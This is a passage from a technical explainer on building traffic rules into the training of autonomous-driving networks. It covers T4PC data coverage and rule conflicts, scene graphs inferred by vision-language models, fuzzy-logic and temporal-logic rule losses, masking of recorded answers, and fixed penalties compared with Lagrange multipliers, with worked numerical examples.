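where |D| is the number of frames in the dataset, |Dᵢ| is the number that satisfy the precondition of rule i, and the brackets mean rounding up. Take the earlier drive of 10,000 frames, 200 of which show the approach to a stop sign, and suppose δ is 5%. The shortfall looks like 300 frames, but adding frames also enlarges the dataset, so 300 would bring the share to only 4.9%. The formula gives (500 − 200) / 0.95, which rounds up to 316. The new share is 516 out of 10,316, just over 5%.

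This check counts frames but does not measure how varied they are, so all 516 could show the same sign on the same street. Toledo's S3C method measures variety by grouping images whose scene graphs have the same structure. In one comparison, the Comma.ai dataset of motorway driving had 522,434 images but only 27,837 distinct graphs, or about 19 images per graph. Cityscapes, a set of 5,000 city images, had 4,902 distinct graphs. However, the software that produced these graphs was unreliable, and a wrong graph can be counted as a new kind of scene. In a spot check of 15 images, the software got nine completely right and made several errors in five.

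The number of relevant frames doesn't reliably predict how well a network will learn a rule. In the T4PC experiments, the network improved more on the rule about accelerating at a green light, which had about 23,000 relevant frames, than on a rule with 57,000, probably because a green light is easier to recognise than an empty lane.

Some missing cases are impossible to collect, and Wörmann and colleagues give the example of a car about to collide with another road user. They suggest filling such gaps with simulated scenes. T4PC instead alters existing frames, starting with those closest to satisfying a rule's precondition. For example, a rule might apply when the car ahead is braking and the ego vehicle is travelling faster than 5 km/h. If a frame has the right scene but a speed of 2 km/h, Toledo and colleagues suggest replacing the recorded speed and keeping the recorded acceleration as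 the correct answer.

Altering a frame can make the recorded driver's response wrong. Gentle braking that was right at 2 km/h could be far too weak at 50 km/h, and the altered frame would then teach the network a mistake. The same problem arises when a developer pastes a car into an image of an empty road, where the recorded driver had no reason to brake. Toledo and colleagues accept that the developer is responsible for designing each alteration so that it preserves a correct answer.

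### When two rules conflict

Two rules conflict if both preconditions can hold at once but no output satisfies both postconditions. T4PC searches the dataset for frames in which two preconditions hold together, then uses a solver to check whether the permitted intervals overlap. The checks for its eight rules took less than 0.01 seconds in total. Checking pairs is enough because if every pair in a group of intervals overlaps, the whole group has at least one value in common.

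The method can only find conflicts between rules that occur in the data, so it could miss one in the published rules. Suppose the car has halted at a stop sign and another car is 8 metres ahead in the same lane. The following-distance rule requires an acceleration of −0.25 or lower because something is within 10 metres. The rule for setting off requires at least 0.75 because nothing is within 7 metres, so no output can satisfy both rules. The researchers used the first rule to train Interfuser and the second to train TCP, so neither model was trained on both.

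When T4PC finds a conflict, it reports the pair and the developer has to rewrite one of the rules. Here, changing 7 metres to 10 would resolve the conflict. But every exception makes a rule longer, and the number of possible conflicts grows quickly as rules are added, from 28 pairs with eight rules to 3,741 pairs if there were 87.

A developer can instead rank the rules, so that the higher-ranked one takes priority when two conflict. Robotics researchers call a ranked set of rules a rulebook. To choose between two actions, a program first compares how badly each would violate the highest-ranked rule. It considers the next rule only if the actions are equal on the first. Better compliance with lower-ranked rules therefore can't make up for a worse violation of a higher-ranked one, as it can in a weighted sum. A rulebook can also leave some pairs of rules unranked.

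Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane, and the car can pass it only by crossing into the opposing lane. The rules are to avoid collisions, stay out of the opposing lane and make progress. If the developer ranks them in that order, the car waits until the van leaves. If making progress ranks above staying out of the opposing lane, the car passes when the road is clear. The developer cannot determine the right ranking from the data or the training method, and traffic codes often leave it to the driver's judgement.

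### Exact graphs in a simulator, inferred graphs on the road

These checks all assume that the scene graph is correct. The graphs in the T4PC experiments were correct because a program read the objects and relations directly from CARLA's internal state. But Toledo notes that the program includes everything within a set distance, so a graph may contain a pedestrian hidden from the camera behind a truck. A rule that responds to that pedestrian would train the network to brake for someone who isn't in its image.

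On a real road, software has to infer the graph from sensor data. Toledo tested whether vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, could do this. The test used 900 images from three collections of real driving (90 for GPT-4 Turbo, because of its cost). For each vehicle, person and bicycle, the models had to report whether it was to the left, in front or to the right, and which of three distance bands it was in. The table gives each model's best F1 score, which would be 1 if the model reported every relation correctly and added no false ones.

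| Model | Image only | Image with correct boxes around objects |
|---|---|---|
| RoadScene2Vec (older scene-graph software) | 0.27 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| LLaVA 1.5, fine-tuned for this task | 0.74 | 0.93 |

The score of 0.93 is an upper bound, because a car would have to draw the boxes itself and would sometimes get them wrong. The fine-tuned model had also trained on other images from the same three collections. But these models date from 2023, and current ones may do much better.

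A more serious limitation is that the graphs contain no traffic lights, signs or lanes, and that their shortest distance band covers everything within 25 metres. Even with a perfect score, they would therefore not be enough to check the red-light rule or T4PC's following-distance rule.

Toledo used the best model, with correct boxes, to monitor three simpler rules about braking for nearby objects in 199 recorded drives. For the rule about objects within 25 metres, the model detected 14 of 19 violations and raised two false alarms. Toledo reports a false-alarm rate of 1%, but in most of the drives without a violation, the car was too slow for the rule to apply. The rate is about 12% among the 17 violation-free drives in which the car was fast enough.

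Nobody has measured how graph errors affect T4PC's training, and Toledo and colleagues leave the question to future work. But under T4PC's rules, a single error could push the network in the wrong direction. In the earlier example frame, the light is red, the recorded driver braked at −0.30 and the network's output is −0.10. With a correct graph, both the recording and the red-light rule push the network to brake harder. If the graph omits the light and the lane ahead is clear for 25 metres, the red-light rule no longer applies, but another of the eight does. It requires acceleration of at least 0.25 when there is no red or yellow light, no stop sign and nothing within 25 metres ahead. The recorded braking breaks that rule, and T4PC ignores recorded answers that break a rule, so the only remaining signal pushes the network to accelerate at a red light.

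Perception errors like this tend to cluster in particular conditions. A few random errors might do little harm, because the correct frames would outweigh them. But if the software mostly misses distant lights, or lights against a low sun, most of the training signal in those conditions could be wrong, and the network would learn to drive through the lights that are hardest to see.

Training allows more time per image than monitoring a moving car does. The fine-tuned model took 5.4 seconds per image in its most accurate mode, which is far too slow to use while driving. But it could process all 400,487 frames of the T4PC dataset in about 25 days, or faster on several machines. People could also correct the graphs by hand before training starts, though they would have trouble deciding which ones to check because the models in Toledo's test don't produce confidence scores for the relations they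 output.

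## Turning a rule into a loss the network can learn from

A program that checks the red-light rule returns only true or false, but backpropagation requires a nonzero slope to adjust the weights. If the light is red, acceleration outputs of 0.30 and 0.29 both violate the rule, so a tiny change in the weights leaves the answer the same and the slope is zero. A rule loss has to be a number that shrinks as the output gets closer to obeying the rule. How a developer builds that number depends on whether the rule restricts a command, a set of labels or a sequence of events.

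### Distance to the permitted interval

T4PC measures how far an output lies outside its permitted interval. For an output v and an interval from l to u:

distance = 0 if l ≤ v ≤ u, otherwise the smaller of |l − v| and |v − u|

Suppose the car is in the rightmost lane at a red light, and the network outputs a steering value of 0.10 and an acceleration of 0.30. Two of T4PC's rules apply. The red-light rule requires an acceleration of at most −0.25. The other rule stops the car from steering off the right-hand side of the road, and requires a steering value below 0.07, or about five degrees. The two rule losses are:

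acceleration: 0.30 − (−0.25) = 0.55

steering: 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03

Outside the interval, each loss falls by as much as the output moves towards the limit, so its slope has a size of 1 whether the violation is large or small. A squared distance would instead have a slope of twice the distance, which is only 0.06 for the steering violation, so training would correct small violations very slowly.

The rule loss has zero slope inside the interval, so it stops acting as soon as the output reaches −0.25 and leaves no safety margin. If the network brakes slightly less on a similar unseen frame, it breaks the rule. A developer who wants a margin could train with a limit of −0.30 and test with −0.25.

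T4PC's eight rules each restrict one output. If a developer combined the acceleration and steering limits in a single rule and used the straight-line distance as the loss, the loss would be √(0.55² + 0.03²), or about 0.551. The slope for steering would be 0.03 / 0.551, or about 0.05, so training would barely correct the steering until it had fixed the acceleration.

The gradient also has to pass through everything between the network and the restricted output. In Interfuser, more than 400 lines of Python code turn the planned path into an acceleration command, and backpropagation can't pass through that code. Toledo and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the part that sets the acceleration. Its average error was 0.04, so when the true acceleration is near the limit of −0.25, its output could fall on the wrong side of the limit.

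### Fuzzy logic for rules about labels

Fuzzy logic treats a detector's score for a label as a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. The replacement for "and", called a t-norm, must give the usual answers when one side is completely true or false. Its result can't depend on the order or grouping of the statements, and can't fall when a statement becomes more true. Each t-norm has a matching formula for "or", and the truth of "not A" is 1 minus the truth of A.

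| T-norm | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) |
| Product | a × b | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) |

In logic, ROAD-R's requirement that anything crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist is the same as "not crossing, or pedestrian, or cyclist". Suppose a detector gives a box scores of 0.8 for "crossing", 0.3 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "cyclist". The three parts of the requirement then have degrees of truth of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The rule loss is 1 minus the degree of truth of the whole requirement:

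| T-norm | Degree of truth | Rule loss | Slope for "crossing" | Slope for "pedestrian" | Slope for "cyclist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Product | 0.496 | 0.504 | 0.63 | −0.72 | −0.56 |

Training raises a score with a negative slope and lowers one with a positive slope. Under the Gödel t-norm, only the part that is already closest to true receives a gradient, so training raises "pedestrian" and does not change the other two scores. The Łukasiewicz t-norm changes all three scores by the same amount. The product t-norm also changes all three, but by different amounts.

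The Łukasiewicz loss can be zero for a prediction that breaks the requirement. If the scores were 0.60, 0.45 and 0.20, the parts would add up to 1.05 and the loss would be zero. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the box would have the label "crossing" and no label for who is crossing. The problem is worse for long requirements. ROAD-R requires each box to have at least one of its ten agent labels. Ten scores of 0.10 add up to 1, so the loss is zero even though none of the labels reaches the threshold.

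### What the added loss did on ROAD-R

Giunchiglia and colleagues added this kind of loss to the six video networks that had broken at least one requirement in more than 90% of their predictions. They trained each network with each t-norm, summing the rule loss over all 243 requirements and multiplying the sum by a fixed weight. They tried weights of 1, 10 and 100, and a weight of 100 never gave the best accuracy.

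They also tried correcting the labels after the network had produced them. A solver searches for a set of labels that satisfies every requirement with the smallest total penalty for changes. When every change carried the same penalty, accuracy fell for all six networks. The researchers then set a higher penalty for changing a label that the network usually gets right and is confident about in the current case, and the correction never reduced accuracy. The correction took at most about a thousandth of a second.

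The table shows accuracy on the standard measure for this task, out of 100, for the Łukasiewicz loss and the confidence-based correction.

| Network | Original | Added loss | Corrected output | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.57 | 27.69 | 27.86 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 31.03 | 30.15 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 31.78 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 31.63 | 30.51 | 31.65 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 31.02 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
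| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.47 | 28.86 | 28.56 |

The added loss improved accuracy by about 0.7 points on average, and the correction improved it by less than 0.1. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers reported the best of three weights and nine thresholds but made no such selection for the original networks.

However, the added loss never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a requirement, whichever of the three t-norms was used. The correction removed every violation by construction. The correction is therefore needed to satisfy the requirements, and the loss is mainly useful for improving accuracy.

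The researchers don't explain why the loss failed to reduce violations, but the mix of requirements is a likely reason. A box with no labels breaks only two of the 243 requirements, so a network can remove nearly all of its rule loss by lowering its scores, even though the box still counts as a violation.

The correction guarantees only that the labels are consistent. Suppose that, for a red light, a network scores "red" at 0.55 and "green" at 0.60, and that it is usually equally reliable on both labels. The solver removes "red" because that change has the lower penalty. The result satisfies all 243 requirements, but the planner receives the wrong label, "green".

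### Fewer labels, larger gains

Rules apply to unlabelled images as well as labelled ones, so they should help most when labels are scarce. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2023) tested this in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* by training RCGRU on different shares of the ROAD-R labels.

The loss first had to fit into memory. A detector evaluates tens of thousands of candidate boxes in each frame, and the standard calculation stores a number for every combination of box, requirement and label. For ten frames with 200 requirements and 50 labels, one such array would take an estimated 20 GiB, and training needs five of them. On a 24 GiB graphics card, the standard method could handle at most 40 requirements. But the longest requirement in ROAD-R involves only 15 labels, and most involve two. The new method goes through the labels one at a time and updates only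 the requirements that involve each one, which made it possible to train with all 243 requirements.

| Share of labels used | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule loss | 24.49 | 26.81 | 31.56 | 33.57 | 33.39 |
| Gödel | 26.34 | 30.76 | 32.71 | 34.39 | 32.16 |
| Łukasiewicz | 26.24 | 29.13 | 34.07 | 33.89 | 34.42 |
| Product | 24.53 | 26.96 | 31.66 | 34.06 | 33.34 |

The largest gain was 3.95 points, for the Gödel loss with 20% of the labels. With all the labels, only the Łukasiewicz loss helped. Small differences in this table mean little, because the network without a rule loss scored slightly worse with all the labels than with 75% of them, and the researchers reported each network's best epoch on the validation data (the test data isn't public). They measured only accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether the networks broke fewer requirements.

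Later work has extended the approach without changing it much. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) applied the Gödel and Łukasiewicz losses to a larger dataset. The biggest improvement was in labelling locations, using the Gödel loss, but training took longer. A survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), describes MOD-CL, a detector that combines a constrained loss with training on partly labelled data, and reports that it significantly improved precision and recall.

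### Rules that unfold over time

Neither of these losses can express "stop, then proceed", which depends on the order of events. Signal temporal logic can, because it applies temporal operators to measured quantities such as speed and distance. It also assigns each rule a robustness value, which is positive if the sequence satisfies the rule and negative if the sequence violates it. The size of the value is the margin of satisfaction or violation.

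The calculation starts with one number per frame. Suppose a car must halt at some point in the next four frames, and "halted" means a speed of at most 0.1 metres per second. The number for each frame is 0.1 minus the speed:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 − speed | −2.9 | −1.4 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

"Eventually" takes the largest of these values and "always" takes the smallest. The rule here is "eventually halted", so its robustness is the largest value, −0.3. The car missed the requirement by 0.3 metres per second, and a developer can use that shortfall as the rule loss.

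Only frame 4 determines the maximum, so only frame 4 receives a gradient. Training would correct the last moment of the approach and ignore the late braking that caused the problem. *Bridging Perception and Planning* (2025), which uses robustness to train a network end to end, reports that the maximum and minimum also create flat regions and make direct backpropagation unstable. The usual solution is to replace the maximum with a smooth formula. A common one is

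smooth maximum = (1/k) × ln(e^(kρ₁) + e^(kρ₂) + … + e^(kρₙ))

where ρ₁ to ρₙ are the values for the frames and k sets how closely the result follows the true maximum. For the four frames above, it gives:

| | Robustness | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | −0.30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| k = 10 | −0.29 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 88% |
| k = 1 | +0.50 | 3% | 15% | 37% | 45% |

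The percentages are each frame's share of the gradient. Lowering k spreads the correction over more of the approach, but at k = 1 the robustness is positive even though the car never stopped. A rule loss based on that value would be zero, so training would not correct the violation. *Bridging Perception and Planning* sets its own smoothing parameter to 300. In the formula above, a value that high would put nearly all of the gradient on frame 4.

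The error also grows with sequence length. If a car moves at 0.4 metres per second for 100 frames, the true robustness is still −0.3, but at k = 10 the smooth value is about +0.16.

Researchers call a robustness measure sound if its sign always matches whether the rule holds. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) uses a smooth measure that is positive if and only if the sequence satisfies the rule. *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) aims for a sound measure whose gradient distribution doesn't depend on sequence length, though its method is for optimising paths, not training a driving network.

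*STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) calculates robustness faster than an earlier method by processing all time steps in parallel instead of one after another. It also smooths the time limits in a rule, so an optimiser can adjust when something must happen as well as what must happen.

*Bridging Perception and Planning* doesn't allow one temporal operator inside another, because more complex formulas made the gradients unstable. This restriction excludes Toledo's stop-sign formula, which has an "until" inside an "always".

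The other obstacle is that a temporal loss needs a sequence that the network's outputs can change, and recorded frames don't provide one. Developers can instead score a path that the network plans, such as Interfuser's ten future positions. *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) uses a differentiable robustness value to guide a network that generates whole paths. A network that outputs one steering and one acceleration value per frame has no path to score unless the developer adds a simulator that backpropagation can pass through.

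### How a network can obey a rule by missing its precondition

A rule of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose the rule is that anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. A pedestrian is crossing, and an uncertain detector gives scores of 0.6 for "crossing", 0.3 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "cyclist". The part of the rule closest to true is "not crossing", at 0.4, so under the Gödel t-norm the whole gradient goes to "crossing" and lowers its score. Once that score falls below the threshold, the box satisfies the rule because the detector no longer reports that anyone is crossing.

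The other two t-norms also lower "crossing", but they raise "pedestrian" and "cyclist" at the same time. If the frame has labels, the accuracy loss pulls "crossing" back up, but an unlabelled frame has no accuracy loss to do this. Stoian and colleagues cite earlier research showing that networks tend to satisfy a constraint in the easiest way.

Their experiment with unlabelled images fits this explanation. They trained on 10% of the data with labels and another 10% without. When the rule loss was active from the start, adding the unlabelled images lowered the Łukasiewicz network's score from 26.24 to 25.48 and hardly changed the Gödel network's. The researchers then trained without the rule loss for a warm-up period before adding it and the unlabelled images. All three networks improved, and the product network reached 27.24, against 24.49 with no rule loss or unlabelled data. A detector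 that already recognises most pedestrians is less likely to resolve a contradiction by not detecting them, but the study didn't test whether this caused the improvement.

T4PC avoids the problem during training because it reads the precondition from the scene graph. If the graph contains a red light for the car's lane, the rule loss applies whether or not the network detected the light, and braking is the only way to reduce it. But if frames with and without a red light look the same to the network, it can't learn to tell them apart, and the rule loss will push it to brake in both.

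### Gradients that are too small to help

Even when the right label receives a gradient, that gradient may be tiny. Detectors commonly produce a score s with a logistic function, which multiplies the gradient by s(1 − s) during backpropagation. This factor is 0.16 for a score of 0.8 but only about 0.01 for a score of 0.99. The rule loss therefore has the least effect on the mistakes the network is most confident about. Cross-entropy, the usual accuracy loss for labels, cancels this factor, but the t-norm losses above don't.

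The way a developer writes a rule can also change its loss. "Pedestrian or pedestrian" means the same as "pedestrian", but if the score for "pedestrian" is 0.5, the product formula gives 0.75 for the first and 0.5 for the second. A long list of requirements can repeat a condition in less obvious ways without anyone noticing. Stoian and colleagues cite two alternatives that don't depend on the wording, Semantic Loss and DL2, but they say many methods of this kind were designed for small or synthetic datasets and wouldn't scale to complex tasks.

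### When the recorded driver breaks the rule

If the recorded driver accelerated at 0.40 to beat a yellow light, the accuracy loss pulls the network's output towards 0.40, while the rule loss pulls it towards −0.25. With squared error for the accuracy loss and a weight of 0.5 on the rule loss, the total loss is lowest at 0.15. The network would learn to speed up at a yellow light, but less than the driver did.

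T4PC handles this by masking. If the recorded answer breaks any rule that applies to the frame, T4PC sets the accuracy loss for that frame to zero:

accuracy loss = 0 if the recorded answer breaks an applicable rule, otherwise ℓ(N(x), y)

The image stays in the training data, but only the rule losses act on it. In the yellow-light frame, nothing pulls the output towards 0.40 any more, so the red-light rule can push it all the way to −0.25. Toledo and colleagues chose masking because they thought sending each bad frame back to a developer could be too expensive.

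Masking removes the whole recorded answer, so if the driver ran the yellow light while steering correctly round a bend, the network loses the steering example along with the mistake. To avoid this, a developer could mask only the acceleration part. The network also loses any indication of how hard to brake, because the rule loss is zero anywhere between −1 and −0.25, so a gentle slowdown and an emergency stop count as equally good.

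With a crude rule, masking can also discard good driving. A driver who sees a red light 50 metres ahead might brake at −0.20, which is sensible but breaks the rule by 0.05. T4PC discards that answer and trains the network to brake harder than the driver did. If a large share of careful drivers break a rule, the rule is probably at fault and needs rewriting. T4PC stores whether each recorded answer satisfies each postcondition, so a developer can check for this before training by counting the masked frames for each rule and looking at some of them.

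### Weighing perception errors by their consequences

If a network only outputs labels, a developer can also base the loss on how the car would act on them. A detection loss may penalize missing a pedestrian in the road and missing one behind a fence equally, but only the first error is likely to cause a collision.

In *Enhancing System-level Safety in Autonomous Driving via Feedback Learning*, Tan, Fan and colleagues (2022) trained a detector this way. Its detections go to a simple controller, which accelerates, holds its speed or brakes. A simulator computes the car's path, and a program uses the objects' true positions to score the result against three ranked rules. The score for hitting pedestrians is the number hit multiplied by the car's speed, and the rule loss is a weighted average of the squared scores.

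The researchers first trained the detector normally, then continued training it with the rule loss, alone or combined with the usual detection loss. They compared the retrained detectors' violation scores with those of the original detector in 50 test scenes.

| Training | Detection accuracy (mAP at 0.5) | Scenes improved | Scenes worse | Scenes unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection loss only | 0.574 | – | – | – |
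| Detection and rule losses | 0.533 | 19 | 5 | 26 |
| Rule loss only | 0.511 | 24 | 0 | 26 |

The detector with the lowest accuracy had the best violation scores. About half of the unchanged scenes had no violations to begin with.

This is a good illustration of the idea but weak evidence for the method. The simulator works from a single still image and moves the car straight ahead while everything else stays still. None of the rules requires the car to make progress, so a detector that reports too many obstacles could score well by making the car stop. Tan and colleagues also turned off most of the usual image alterations in the second stage and didn't train a comparison detector under the same conditions without the rule loss. Finally, the controller chooses between three fixed commands, so a small change in a detection usually leaves the command the same. The slope is then zero, as it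 is for a true-or-false check, and the researchers don't explain how they get a useful gradient despite this.

A simpler approach would be to score errors by geometry. *FuzzRisk* (2024) uses a measure of how well a detector's boxes cover the real objects as seen from the car, and cites earlier work in which this measure correlated strongly with collision rates in simulation. *FuzzRisk* uses the measure to estimate risk while driving, but a developer could try a differentiable version as a training loss, without a controller or a simulator.

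## Weighing rules against accuracy: fixed penalties and Lagrange multipliers

A rule loss measures how badly an output breaks a rule, but a developer still has to decide how much a violation matters compared with accuracy. Take another driver who accelerates at a yellow light, this time at 0.20, where the red-light rule requires −0.25 or lower. A developer who doesn't mask that recorded answer gets this total loss for an output a:

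(a − 0.2)² + λ × max(0, a + 0.25)

Here λ is the weight on the rule loss. When a is above −0.25, the slope of the total loss is 2(a − 0.2) + λ, which is zero at a = 0.2 − λ/2. With a weight of 0.3, the network learns an output of 0.05, so the car still speeds up at a yellow light. A weight of 0.9 brings the output down to −0.25, and any higher weight leaves it there.

The weight needed depends on the frame. If the driver had accelerated at 0.60, reaching −0.25 would take a weight of 1.7. In a real network, a change that improves the output for one frame also alters the outputs for many others, so nobody can calculate the right λ before training. A developer can guess a value and keep it fixed, or let training adjust it.

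### An early attempt with a fixed weight

In *Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control*, Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues (2018) used fixed weights to train networks for TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. They recorded a simple controller driving on ten tracks with no other cars. Their network had two output branches on top of shared layers. One learned steering and acceleration from the recordings, and the other learned steering from both the recordings and two rules, which required the car to steer back towards the middle when it was close to either edge. The total loss was the first branch's loss plus λ times the second's.

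They measured the steering error and a "danger" score, which added up how far the steering broke the rules. On the easier of their two datasets, raising λ, the weight on safety, improved both scores for the branch trained only on recordings. When λ became too high, training got worse, especially for the branch with the rules. On the more varied dataset, setting λ too high worsened the rule branch's danger score.

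Ghosh and colleagues think the rules had become too strict to enforce. Large gradient steps could also cause this. In the yellow-light example, suppose λ is 10, the learning rate is 0.05 and the output is −0.24, just above the rule's limit of −0.25. The slope is −0.88 + 10 = 9.12, so the next step takes the output to about −0.70, much harder braking than the rule requires. The output then gradually rises until it crosses the limit, and the rule loss pushes it down again.

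The same researchers describe a second method as constrained optimisation, but its weight is also constant. They tested it on a toy road with ten positions and an obstacle. In the training data, the car took the best action 80% of the time and each of the other two 10%. Without a rule, the network assigned a probability of about 10% to turning off the road from the first position. With a rule against such turns and a weight of 1.0, the probability fell to 0.9%. They note that a larger weight would reduce it further, but the training problem includes no threshold for deciding whether 0.9% is low enough.

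### A problem that no fixed weight solves

Ramirez and colleagues argue that when a requirement is non-negotiable, developers should state a limit and solve the constrained problem directly. One of their reasons is that a fixed weight may be unable to produce the right answer, however carefully a developer chooses it. They show this with a problem that has only one variable, x, between 0 and π/2:

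minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε

In this example, the accuracy loss is cos x, the amount of violation is sin x, and the limit ε on violation is 0.5. The sine rises with x, so x can be at most arcsin 0.5, or about 0.524. The cosine falls as x rises, so the accuracy loss is lowest at this maximum x, where it is about 0.866.

Now replace the limit with a fixed weight c and minimise cos x + c sin x. The second derivative of this sum is −cos x − c sin x, which is negative everywhere between 0 and π/2. The graph is therefore shaped like a hill, and its lowest point must be at one end. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, which leaves these outcomes:

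- If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the violation is 1, twice the limit.
- If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where there is no violation but the accuracy loss is as high as it can be.
- If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie.

No weight gives 0.524 because of the shape of the trade-off between the two losses. Plotting the accuracy loss against the violation for every x gives a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, and minimizing a weighted sum of the two can only reach the ends of that curve. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a developer can't check whether a real network's trade-off has this shape without solving the constrained problem first.

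This argument is weaker for rule losses. If the developer penalizes only the part of sin x that exceeds the limit, by minimizing cos x + c × max(0, sin x − ε), any c above √((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) gives the correct answer. That threshold is about 1.73 when ε is 0.5. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exclude penalties on violations from their criticism. A rule loss is already zero when the rule is obeyed, so if the constraint level is zero, a large enough fixed weight can work in principle. The criticism applies in full when the level is above zero and the developer penalizes the whole average rule loss, including the part that the level permits.

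### What it costs to search for a weight

Even if a suitable weight exists, finding it may take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with the requirement that at most 50% of its connections remain active. They searched for the weight by repeatedly halving the range that contained it (on a logarithmic scale) and stopped within one percentage point of the limit:

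| Run | Weight on the penalty | Active connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took seven full training runs, and the chosen network was still slightly over the limit. The paper cites earlier work in which a constrained method needed one run. But every network in the table had a training accuracy of at least 99.96%, even the one with only 25.3% of its connections. A developer could have stopped after the second run with a network that met the limit with no measurable loss of training accuracy.

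Their other experiment has a real trade-off between accuracy and the constraint. The model had to separate 400 points into two equally common classes while keeping its average predicted probability of the first class at 70% or more. They tried the same 20 values as fixed weights and as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier. None of the fixed weights came within a percentage point of 70%, while 15 of the step sizes did. The multiplier runs that reached the target had an accuracy of 84.25%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest.

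Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good weight between 1 and 2.15. It probably would have, because the multiplier settled at 1.83. The experiment therefore shows that a step size is easier to choose than a weight, but it does not show that every fixed weight would fail. It also shows how much an awkward requirement can reduce accuracy, which was 99.75% without it.

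Finding good penalty weights is much harder with several rules, because the best weight for one depends on the others. Trying every combination of five values for each of T4PC's eight rules would take 5⁸, or 390,625, training runs. That is impractical, so a developer would settle for weights that look acceptable. If the developer instead states a limit, such as an average violation of at most 0.01, anyone can at least check whether the finished network meets it.

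Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit some purposes better. For example, a passenger may prefer gentle braking, but braking has no obvious threshold at which it becomes unacceptably rough, so a penalty is a natural way to express the preference. They also accept that fixed penalties are simple, often give adequate results, and avoid the instability that constrained training can have. But they argue that an adequate trade-off isn't the same as meeting a requirement. This argument is convincing for running red lights, but less so for a crude rule such as braking whenever anything is within 10 metres, which a careful developer might not want the model to follow strictly.

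### Letting training set the weight

The Lagrangian method turns the weight into a variable. After each update to the network, training compares the average rule loss g with its limit ε and adjusts the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (g − ε))

η is the step size for the multiplier λ, separate from the network's learning rate. λ rises when the violation is above the limit, which gives the rule more weight in the next network updates, and falls when the violation is below it, which gives accuracy relatively more weight. Setting η to zero gives a fixed penalty.

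In the yellow-light example, take a limit of zero, a step size of 0.5 and a starting λ of 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the output reaches its best value for the current λ before each update:

| Updates so far | λ | Output | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.088 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 0.394 | 0.003 | 0.253 |
| 3 | 0.520 | −0.060 | 0.190 |
| 10 | 0.849 | −0.225 | 0.025 |
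| 20 | 0.897 | −0.249 | 0.001 |

Each update removes a quarter of the remaining violation. λ approaches 0.9, the weight at which the violation vanishes, without the developer having to know that value. If the driver had accelerated at 0.60, λ would have approached 1.7 instead.

The step size affects how quickly this happens. With a step size of 0.1, each update removes only 5% of the violation, and about 0.16 would remain after 20 updates. Some of the failures in the experiment with 400 points occurred because the multiplier grew too slowly to reach its target before training ended.

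Constrained training adds little computation per step. Ramirez and colleagues measured increases in training time of 5.2% and 1.6% in two experiments. But it may also need more steps. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021), Chamon, Paternain and colleagues trained an image classifier to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, and needed two to five times as many passes through the data as the standard method for doing this.

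That experiment also shows an advantage of letting the weight change during training. The multiplier rose above 200 early on and ended between 0 and 0.5. Chamon and colleagues suggest that the constraint first guided the network towards a good region, after which a small weight was enough. A fixed weight of 0.5 might never have moved the network to that region, while a fixed weight of 200 would have kept penalising violations heavily throughout training.

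### Multipliers that overshoot or never settle

A multiplier can fall only when g − ε is negative. If the limit is zero and the rule loss can't be negative, the multiplier can never fall. Suppose the step size in the example is 3. The first update takes λ from 0 to 1.35, well past the 0.9 needed. The violation is now zero, so λ stays at 1.35.

In the one-frame example this does no harm, because the output stays at −0.25. It matters more when training a real network, because each update estimates the violation from a small batch of frames. Every batch with a violation raises the multiplier, and no batch lowers it, so late in training the rule may carry far more weight than it needs and reduce accuracy in other frames.

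A small positive limit lets the multiplier fall, but only slowly. With a limit of 0.05 and a step size of 0.5, λ can fall by at most 0.025 per update, so it would need at least 18 updates to get from 1.35 back to 0.9. A single update could raise it by 0.2.

A developer could instead use the signed quantity a + 0.25, which becomes negative when the car brakes harder than necessary. The multiplier can then fall as quickly as it rises. But if the developer averages the signed values over many frames, harder braking than necessary in some frames can cancel violations in others. For example, an output of −0.85 in one frame would offset accelerating at 0.35 through a red light in another.

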